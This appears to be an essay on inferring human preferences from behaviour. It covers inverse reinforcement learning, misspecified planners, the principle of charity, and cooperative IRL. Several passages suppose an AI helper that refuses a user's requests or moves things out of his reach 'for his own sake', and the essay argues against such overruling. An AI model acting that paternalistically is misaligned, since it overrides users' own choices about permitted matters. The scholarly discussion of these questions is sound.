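Armstrong and Mindermann call the extra assumptions an observer needs "normative" because they concern which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and can't be inferred from behaviour alone. People must share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about what others want and when others are being foolish. One of them may be the evaluative model's assumption that people mostly want things worth wanting.

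The usual assumption in inverse reinforcement learning is that people choose the best action, apart from random slips. This rules out most of the strange planners, but it also makes the observer mistake every regular failing for a preference. If Max forgets his umbrella every Monday because he is tired, the observer will conclude that he minds getting wet less on Mondays. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a similar error by automated systems that show people manipulative advertisements and then treat the resulting purchases as proof that people really like the products.

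*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) distinguishes two ways to make the assumed planner more realistic. Researchers can add known biases by hand or try to learn the planner from data.

Owain Evans and his colleagues took the first approach. They inferred people's preferences together with particular biases, such as planning only a few steps ahead or giving too much weight to immediate rewards. Suppose Max buys a doughnut whenever he passes the bakery, but often takes a longer route to avoid it. An observer who allows for temptation can conclude that he would rather not eat doughnuts. One who assumes he plans well has to explain the longer route in some other way. But this approach works only for biases someone has thought of in advance. A longer list of biases also gives the observer more ways to explain away what Max does, so she needs other evidence that he has them.

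Researchers can instead learn the planner from tasks where they already know what people want, then use it to infer what people want in other tasks. They can also start with a nearly rational planner and adjust it to fit the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a paper that tried both methods as a promising first attempt. With the first method, researchers have to assume that people have the same biases in both sets of tasks, and with the second, that people's planning is close to rational. Either assumption may be wrong, and researchers can't check it from the behaviour they want to explain.

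An observer could also look at how the agent reaches decisions. If Alice were a computer program, the observer could read the code to see whether she calculated her chances from her cards or from Bob's behaviour. But the observer would have to know what the variables stand for, and this is much harder with a brain. Even the full program may not be enough to identify what an agent wants. Armstrong describes an agent that presses one button until somebody flips a switch, and then presses another. The same program is consistent with the switch stopping the agent from doing what it wants, freeing it to do what it wants, or changing what it wants.

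### When the reward is known

An observer who already knows what someone wants can infer what he believes from his choices. Economists have done this with tennis players. They assumed that a server is trying to win and inferred his beliefs from where he chose to serve. If he keeps choosing a serve that wins less often than another would, the natural conclusion is that he has misjudged his chances rather than that he dislikes winning.

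This reverses the usual problem and largely avoids it, because few people would dispute what a tennis player wants. But the observer still needs to assume that the player acts on his beliefs. A player who knows which serve is best but falls back on an old habit under pressure would look like one who was wrong about which serve is best.

An observer who knows an agent's reward may still be too uncertain about its beliefs to predict what it will do in a new setting. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study AI systems whose aims the observer knows and which always choose the best action according to their own model of the world. They also assume that each system correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the setting where the observer has watched it.

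In their example, a medical system chooses between two treatments and has learned exactly how often each goes with a good result and with high or low blood pressure. A hospital might then use it for patients whose blood pressure is fixed by another drug. Two causal accounts fit all the data so far. On one, the first treatment would succeed in 20 per cent of the new patients and the second in 80 per cent. On the other, the figures would be 80 and 40 per cent. The system would choose a different treatment depending on which account it had learned, and its past behaviour doesn't show which that is.

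Bellot and colleagues work out exactly when an observer can still rule out at least one decision by such a system. This tends to be easier if the new condition was already common in the old setting, since the observer then has more evidence about how the system expects things to turn out. Their analysis assumes that the system chooses perfectly and that the observer knows its aim, so an observer who is also unsure about either could infer less.

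### When the assumed planner is slightly wrong

No one knows exactly how people turn wants into actions, so it matters how much a small error in the observer's assumptions changes the conclusion. In the cupboard example, chocolate is the better guess only if the chance that Max is mistaken is above one in eight. An observer who puts that chance at one in ten instead of three in ten will conclude that Max probably wants biscuits.

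In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) specify mathematically how far real behaviour can depart from the assumed rule before the error in the inferred reward exceeds a given limit. They conclude that even a very mild error in the rule can lead to a very large error in the reward.

The softmax rule shows one way this can happen. Suppose β is 1 and Max takes an umbrella on 99.9 per cent of rainy mornings. The observer infers that taking it is worth about 6.9 more to him than leaving it. If he took it on 99.99 per cent of them, she would infer 9.2. The second estimate is a third higher, although the two habits differ by less than one morning in a thousand. An occasional lapse that the rule doesn't allow for, such as grabbing the wrong bag, could easily account for that difference in habit. If he took the umbrella about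 half the time, a change of one morning in a thousand would alter her estimate by only about 0.004.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more hopeful in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They too find that a small bias can produce an error of any size if someone designs the bias to do as much damage as possible. But under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the assumed planner. A more accurate model of human behaviour would then reliably give a more accurate account of what people want.

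These results don't contradict each other, because a worst-case guarantee has to cover biases that people might not have. Human biases weren't designed to mislead observers, but they are systematic, so they don't cancel out as random slips would, and more data will make an observer more confident of the wrong answer. An inferred reward is therefore safest to use for decisions that would be the same under several plausible planners.

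### People who are still learning

A planner can also change during observation. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a service that recommends films to someone who is still finding out what she likes. She may try several genres before she settles on thrillers. The service records what she chooses but not how much she enjoys it, so it could wrongly infer settled tastes from her early experiments.

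The researchers prove what an observer can learn about a person's preferences under two assumptions about her. The first is only that she learns from experience, so her average loss from not choosing the best option shrinks towards zero. The observer can then do well at identifying her favourite by naming whatever she chose last. But no method is guaranteed to recover how much she prefers it to everything else. Once she watches only thrillers, for example, her choices give no further evidence about whether she likes comedies nearly as much or hates them.

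The other assumption is that her estimates of her own tastes become accurate and that she always chooses by the softmax rule. If the observer fixes the overall level of the rewards in advance, he can then recover the strength of her preferences from how often she picks each genre. Her mistakes help him do this because the more reward a mistake loses, the less often she makes it. This works only if her mistakes do follow that pattern, so the observer gains the extra information by assuming more about the planner.

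### Choices made without much attention

People's judgements also depend on what they notice. Developers often train AI systems by showing people two answers to a question and asking which is better. The standard model converts the share of people who choose each answer into a difference in reward, so an even split gives the two answers equal reward. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, points out that people may split evenly even when one answer is much worse, if its fault is hard to spot.

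Xing describes each choice by a simple equation:

log odds of choosing an answer = default + attention × difference in reward

The default covers influences such as the order of the answers or a liking for a familiar format. Attention is high when the difference is easy to see, and close to zero when the difference is hidden. An observer who sees only the choices generally can't separate the three quantities on the right. For example, a difference of 4 with attention of 0.1 produces the same choices as a difference of 0.4 with attention of 1.

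This can put answers in the wrong order even when most people judge every pair correctly. In an invented example that follows the pattern of one of Xing's, A is the best of three answers, C is the worst, and people compare each pair 100 times. They prefer A to B 53 times. They find C's faults easier to see beside B than beside A, so they prefer B to C 62 times but A to C only 53 times. B then wins 109 times in all and A only 106, so the standard model ranks B first.

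Xing also examined votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare the answers of different language models. If a single score for each model explained the votes, the log odds around any loop of comparisons, such as A against B, B against C and C against A, would add up to zero. The sums differed from zero by more than chance would explain. Uneven attention could cause this, and so could voters wanting different things from a chatbot. The votes alone aren't enough to tell which is responsible.

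More votes of the same kind would not show whether a difference is small or hidden, just as watching Max at the left cupboard on more evenings would not show whether he was following his tastes or making a mistake. Other measurements may help. In a separate set of visual judgements, Xing found that response times gave information about the size of the difference that the choices alone did not, and that people tended to favour the option they had looked at more.

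## Using judgements of value to read behaviour

An observer has some idea of what is worth having before she sees anyone make a choice. In the evaluative teleological model, she uses this idea to interpret what people do. She expects them to pursue goals she can see as worth pursuing, and if an act seems pointless, she suspects that the agent has made a mistake or that she is missing a fact.

Perner and Roessler proposed the model to explain how people understand one another, and few researchers seem to have used it to infer preferences. Applying it to Max's cupboards, to the choice between rival reward functions and to machines that help people goes beyond their proposal.

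### Charity in interpretation

Philosophers have long argued that interpreting people involves judgements of value. In 1970 Davidson wrote that to make sense of someone, we should look for a theory on which he is consistent, "a believer of truths, and a lover of the good", by our own standards. Philosophers call this the principle of charity. The encyclopedia entry *Davidson, Donald (1917–2003)* explains that interpretation needs such a principle because we account for some of what someone does by the difference between how things are and how he sees them. If we could credit him with any outlook at all, we could account for anything he did, so our account would explain nothing.

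Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl and nothing about his mind, and asks what would settle what Karl believes and wants. Of the six principles he offers, the Rationalization Principle requires Karl's beliefs and desires to give him good reasons for what he does, and the Principle of Charity requires them to be the ones he ought to have.

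Lewis prefers a version of charity that allows for the life Karl has led over a cruder one that would give him our own opinions and tastes. We should assume that Karl makes the mistakes we would have made on his evidence, and that he has basic values like ours, though his different beliefs may lead him to different desires. The likeness in basic values is only approximate, since Karl's upbringing may have taught him to like raw eel.

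Lewis asks how the physical facts determine the mental ones, and he dramatizes the question by imagining an interpreter who knows all the physical facts. He says he is not describing how anyone could find out what Karl thinks. A real observer could use his principles as working assumptions, but she would have far less evidence than the imagined interpreter.

Elliott's *Radical Misinterpretation* defends Lewis's theory and explains why it needs more than one kind of principle. Principles of fit, as Lewis later called them, connect beliefs and desires with evidence and behaviour. Many sets of beliefs and desires satisfy them equally well, just as the facts about which things are hotter than others fit both Celsius and Fahrenheit. Lewis therefore added "principles of humanity", which favour attitudes that would be reasonable for someone who had lived the life of the person being interpreted.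 They count against attributing to someone a basic craving for a saucer of mud, to use Anscombe's example. Elliott stresses that such presumptions can be overturned, and that Lewis expected people to be only roughly rational.

The principles of humanity address a problem close to Armstrong and Mindermann's, in which many pairs of planner and reward produce the same behaviour. The principles of fit serve as an assumed planner, and the principles of humanity serve as a prior over rewards. Lewis also identified Karl's mental states partly by what the same physical states usually do in other people, which is information that Armstrong and Mindermann's observer lacks. If Karl is unusual, he may therefore have an ordinary desire that has odd effects in him.

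Davidson and Lewis use charity to decide which beliefs and desires a person has, so theirs are belief-desire accounts in which the interpreter's values limit what can be ascribed. In Perner and Roessler's account, an observer can explain an act by what is good about its goal, without ascribing a desire. But both approaches imply a similar way to infer someone's goal, which is to start by favouring goals that seem worth pursuing.

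### An allergy to biscuits

The cupboard example, again with invented numbers, shows how much such a starting point can matter. Max goes to the left cupboard, which contains biscuits, while the chocolate is in the right one. An observer who began with a 0.2 chance that he wanted biscuits, and a 0.3 chance that he had the cupboards mixed up, put the chance that he wanted chocolate at 0.67.

Suppose she now learns that Max is allergic to biscuits. They would make him ill, so she lowers her estimate of the chance that he wants them to 0.02 and changes nothing else.

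| What Max wants and believes | Chance beforehand | Chance of going left | Product | Chance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants chocolate, correct about the cupboards | 0.686 | 0.1 | 0.0686 | 0.20 |
| Wants chocolate, has them reversed | 0.294 | 0.9 | 0.2646 | 0.76 |
| Wants biscuits, correct about the cupboards | 0.014 | 0.9 | 0.0126 | 0.04 |
| Wants biscuits, has them reversed | 0.006 | 0.1 | 0.0006 | under 0.01 |

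The chance that Max wants chocolate is now 0.96, and the chance that he has the cupboards mixed up is 0.77, compared with 0.55 when she knew nothing about the allergy. If he is mistaken, her judgement of value has let her work out what he wants from a single action that seemed to suggest the opposite, and she can warn him before he eats anything.

But Max may want the biscuits anyway, perhaps because his reaction is mild and he thinks they are worth it. The observer gives this a chance of only 4 per cent, and if it is true, seeing him set off for the left cupboard every evening won't correct her. Even if she sees him open the door, look at the biscuits and take one, she will raise the chance that he wants them to only 26 per cent, assuming that people who can see both options still pick the wrong one a tenth of the time. A second informed choice would raise it to 76 per cent and a third to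 97 per cent. Without the allergy, she would have put it at 81 per cent after the first.

If she had started with a probability of zero, no number of biscuits would have changed her mind. She should therefore let a judgement of value lower the probability of a goal but never reduce it to zero.

She should also ask whether Max knows about the allergy. An observer who relies on pure teleology considers only the fact that biscuits are bad for him, so she would lower the chance that biscuits are his goal even if his test results were still in an unopened envelope. An observer who takes his perspective would not lower it until he had read them, because before then he would see no new reason to avoid biscuits.

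The observer could use statistics here rather than values, and if she has good data on how often people with allergies eat what they are allergic to, she should use it. Her sense of what is worth wanting matters most when she has no such data because the situation is new or peculiar to one person.

### Acts that seem to make no sense

*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of how badly an observer can misread behaviour by taking it at face value. Someone waiting to cross a busy road is standing in a bike lane. An observer who assumes that he knows this might conclude that he is trying to get hit by a bicycle. Nearly everyone would instead conclude that he hasn't noticed the lane.

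The study tested this kind of inference with mazes in which some blocks had passages, marked in a lighter colour, that a walker might not realize he could use. In one set of three mazes, a simulated walker preferred a pink goal but didn't know about the passages. Without them, he could reach the pink goal in only one maze, so he settled for a yellow goal in the other two. A standard inverse reinforcement learning program, which assumed that he understood the maze, confidently inferred that he preferred yellow. A program that also modelled how he might see the maze correctly inferred that he preferred pink. When 100 people watched replays of the walks, their answers were much closer to the second program's.

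Rane and colleagues also calculate how much an observer can lose by ignoring this possibility. The worst-case loss is proportional to how wrong she is about where the person thinks his actions lead, and it grows steeply as he gives more weight to later rewards.

The program, however, infers the walker's preference between pink and yellow from the maze where he could reach both goals, without any judgement of which is worth wanting. We usually haven't seen the man in the street choose between being hit and not being hit. We infer that he is unaware of the bike lane because we know that being hit is bad for him. The experiment supports inferring wants and beliefs together, but the bike lane example also relies on a judgement of value.

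That judgement is safe because hardly anyone wants a collision, but others are less safe. Suppose Max walks past a free lunch because he is fasting for religious reasons, and an observer who sees no point in fasting decides that he didn't notice the food. She is treating a difference in values as a mistake on his part. She will keep making such errors, mostly about people who don't share her outlook.

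Discussing moral development, Roessler and Perner warn that teleology can foster marginalization as well as cooperation, because someone who relies on it may see people whose actions baffle her as unsuitable partners. They think she needs to extend her sympathies before she has much of a grip on morality.

A machine that interpreted millions of people by a single set of values would make the same mistakes about every member of a minority. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar danger in training AI systems on people's judgements of which answers are harmful. If most of the judges are insensitive to some form of discrimination, a system that follows the majority will be too.

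Lewis's version of charity offers some protection, because it asks what we would want if we had lived Karl's life. But to apply it to a man who is fasting, an observer has to know something about his religion. If she can't think of anything good about an act, she should consider that she may be missing a fact.

### Inferring values from other values

An observer can also infer what someone values from the other things that person values. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, starts from the fact that people value far more than their behaviour ever shows. He values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, but has never had the chance to run away from one. He is just as confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom either.

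Statistics can fill some of these gaps, as when a music service predicts that a listener will like a band she has never heard. They are less useful for very personal situations, and they can't help with a catastrophe that has never happened. De Font-Reaulx argues that we can still predict what people would want in such cases, because most of what they value is a means to something else.

In his main example, Miriam doesn't want to catch flu and believes that a vaccine would help. An observer who knows this can infer that she values being vaccinated and will probably get a flu shot. An observer who sees her getting the shot can reason in the other direction, from the shot to the value of being vaccinated and from that to the value of avoiding flu.

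On this account, the value of an outcome is how good it is in itself plus the difference it makes to other things the person cares about. To find that difference, we add up the value of each further result, weighted by how likely the person thinks it would be if the outcome occurred. We then subtract the same sum worked out for the case where the outcome doesn't occur.

Suppose catching flu is worth −100 to Miriam and avoiding it is worth 0. She thinks her chance of flu is 10 per cent with the vaccine and 30 per cent without it. Her prospects are therefore worth −10 with the vaccine and −30 without it, a difference of 20. If the needle itself is worth −5 to her, vaccination is worth 15 to her overall. If she thought she was already immune, it would be worth −5.

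The probabilities must reflect what the vaccine would cause. Many vaccinated people may be nurses, who are exposed to more flu than most people, so learning that someone is vaccinated might make flu seem more likely. That is no reason for Miriam to avoid the vaccine. De Font-Reaulx therefore asks what she would expect if someone intervened to bring about the outcome, without changing her view of what usually leads to it.

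He thinks that inverse reinforcement learning has neglected these connections because it represents a person's values with a single number for each outcome. A program that observes Miriam getting the vaccine may infer that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself. It could then predict that she will get another flu shot, but not that she will avoid a colleague who is coughing.

Reasoning from means to ends is less secure than reasoning from ends to means. Miriam may have had the shot because her employer insists on it or because she visits her grandmother every week. Every chain of means and ends also stops at something she values for its own sake, which an observer has to identify in some other way. To predict that Macron's cousin would dislike a scorpion, de Font-Reaulx has to assume that the cousin cares about his health, which is the kind of assumption that charity supplies.

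Although its title mentions "values", the paper gives a belief-desire account with more structure. De Font-Reaulx takes values to be psychological facts and says that readers can substitute "desire" or "preference". The evaluative teleological model would instead explain Miriam's shot by the facts that flu is unpleasant and that the vaccine prevents it. If Miriam wrongly believes that the vaccine is useless, De Font-Reaulx's formula predicts that she won't get it, while an observer who uses pure teleology expects that she will.

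He also leaves open whether a machine should help someone pursue something they value only because of a false belief. Suppose a man values smoking only because he thinks it will hardly affect his health, and would stop if he knew the truth. We can use the formula to work out how much the man values smoking now and how much he would value it if he were better informed, but not to decide which of these the machine should act on.

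### A helper that learns what Max wants

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a well-known proposal for helpful machines, describes a game played by a human and a robot. Both receive the human's reward, but at first only the human knows what it is. The robot does best by finding out what she wants and helping her get it.

The robot learns about her desires without acquiring them. If it sees that she wants coffee in the morning, it should learn to make her coffee, not to want some itself. Its objective stays the same, and only its information about her reward changes.

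Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also show that someone who wants a robot to learn from her should not always act efficiently. In one of their examples, a person, here called Max, first makes two items, which can be paperclips or staples, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose each paperclip is worth 0.52 to Max and each staple 0.48. If he were alone, he would make two paperclips. But a robot that assumed he was acting efficiently, and had no prior information about the strength of his preference, would infer that a paperclip was probably worth much more to him than a staple. It would make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to him. If he instead makes one of each, and the robot infers that he values them almost equally, it will make 50 of each, worth 50. He loses 0.04 on his own turn but gains 3.2 on the robot's.

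An observer who relies on the principle of efficiency has to know whether the person she is watching is also trying to tell her something.

A helper that followed the evaluative teleological model would instead ask what there is reason to do. On Roessler and Perner's account, toddlers help because they see such reasons. The helper would make coffee because coffee would be good for Max, and learning that he likes coffee would be one way to discover that.

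For most everyday requests, the two helpers would do the same thing, and they would often agree even when Max was mistaken about the facts. If he minds being ill but reaches for biscuits without knowing he is allergic to them, a cooperative robot that knew about the allergy would have grounds to stop him, because illness lowers his own reward.

The robot in the cooperative game and the evaluative helper would disagree about what Max wants for its own sake. Suppose he knows that the biscuits will make him ill and doesn't much care. In the cooperative game, his reward is fixed and he knows what it is, so he can't be wrong about how much illness matters, and the robot fetches the biscuits. The evaluative helper weighs his pleasure against his illness and might refuse. If Max wanted to ruin a rival's papers out of spite, the evaluative helper would see no reason to help, but the robot would count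 his satisfaction as a gain unless its designers had included the rival's interests too.

The evaluative helper seems wiser in the second case, but it can go wrong in more ways. Like the cooperative robot, it can be mistaken about what Max wants, and it can also be mistaken about what is good for him.

### What people choose and what they endorse

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the idea that a machine should simply maximize the satisfaction of people's preferences. They point out that saying Max prefers one option to another might mean that he tends to choose it, likes it more, or judges it better overall. None of these explains why he prefers it, and without an explanation, a machine is unlikely to predict his preferences about something new in a way he would endorse.

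They therefore suggest that researchers model decisions in three stages. A person first assesses the options by several values, such as beauty or health. He then weighs the values against one another as far as he can, and then decides. Sometimes he can't complete the second stage. In one of their examples, someone must choose between staying in a democracy, where he risks severe poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. He may find neither option better and still not think them equally good. If he emigrates, an observer who assigns each country a single number will wrongly conclude that he has settled how much freedom is worth to him.

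Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree with Perner and Roessler that people act for reasons, but they allow desires and acts of will to count as reasons, as well as judgements of value. They also argue that even if reasons turned out not to cause people's actions, a machine could still look for considerations that would justify those actions.

To account for mistakes, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour "resource rationality", the assumption that people make sensible use of limited time, memory and attention. Habits, for example, save the effort of planning. An observer who makes this assumption can allow for errors and give more weight to decisions that someone thought about for longer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that this may avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem.

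Resource rationality seems to solve only part of the problem. Like the requirement that the planner be good at getting the reward, it counts against the explanation in which Max always acts against his own interests, but not the one in which he is rewarded for doing exactly what he does. An observer who judges values can object to the second explanation as well, because there is nothing good about making exactly those movements for their own sake.

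Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss a proposal that, when people are misinformed, machines should aim at what they would want if they knew more or had thought harder. This gives a plausible answer about the smoker, who would want to stop. It is less helpful when people's values change without their learning anything, for instance because they drift, take up a new way of life or adapt to an oppressive or addictive environment. In these cases, neither the earlier nor the later preferences are better informed.

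*Constructive Alignment* (2026) raises the same difficulty about a person at a single time. It describes preferences as layered, with immediate wants, longer-term commitments and more abstract values, and says it is unclear which layer a machine should treat as authoritative. It also argues that people partly form their preferences by interacting with the machine. If a film service keeps offering Max thrillers until he wants nothing else, it will satisfy his preferences perfectly. A test that measures only whether he gets what he wants can't distinguish this service from one that respected his judgement.

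On the evaluative teleological model, people can be wrong about what is good for them even after careful thought, so what they endorse on reflection should not always take priority. When Max takes the longer route to avoid the bakery and its doughnuts, he seems to endorse doing so. But he may avoid doughnuts because his parents taught him to be ashamed of pleasure, and he might be better off eating one now and then. His endorsement is a fact about his mind, and it doesn't settle whether the longer route is good for him.

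### Paternalism

Some people worry about letting an observer use judgements of value because, if she can decide that Max is wrong about his own good, she can also dismiss anything he does that she dislikes. The stronger her views, the less his behaviour can correct them. For example, she might see him go to the biscuits, infer that he must have wanted chocolate, and move the biscuits out of his reach for his own sake.

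A defender can reply that every method of inferring preferences already includes some standard of error. An observer who assumes the softmax rule treats Max's less rewarding choices as slips. One who assumes that he always does what is best for him treats no choice as a slip, and so has to say that a man who relapses into drinking wanted to. That assumption isn't neutral either, and a machine that acted on it would keep serving him alcohol. Since every observer needs a standard, it is better to state it openly so that people can object to it.

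The reply is right that some standard is unavoidable, but that doesn't make all standards equal. The usual planners score Max's choices by how well they serve his own aims, whereas an evaluative observer also judges the aims. Max has more reason to resent being corrected about his aims than about how he pursues them, and an observer who corrects his aims is more likely to be wrong.

A better defence separates what the observer infers from what she does about it. Concluding that Max has probably made a mistake doesn't entitle her to overrule him. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a good assistant as one that is unsure what people want and doesn't claim to know which option is best when a choice is hard. It helps people make an informed choice and leaves the choice to them. But in their account, a good assistant might try to dissuade someone who wishes harm on others out of anger, and might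 refuse to carry out the harm if asked.

In the cupboard example, the observer can tell Max that the biscuits are on the left. If he had the cupboards mixed up, he will thank her and go to the other one. If he wanted biscuits, he will be briefly irritated. Either way, she will learn more about what he wants from his next move than she did from his first.
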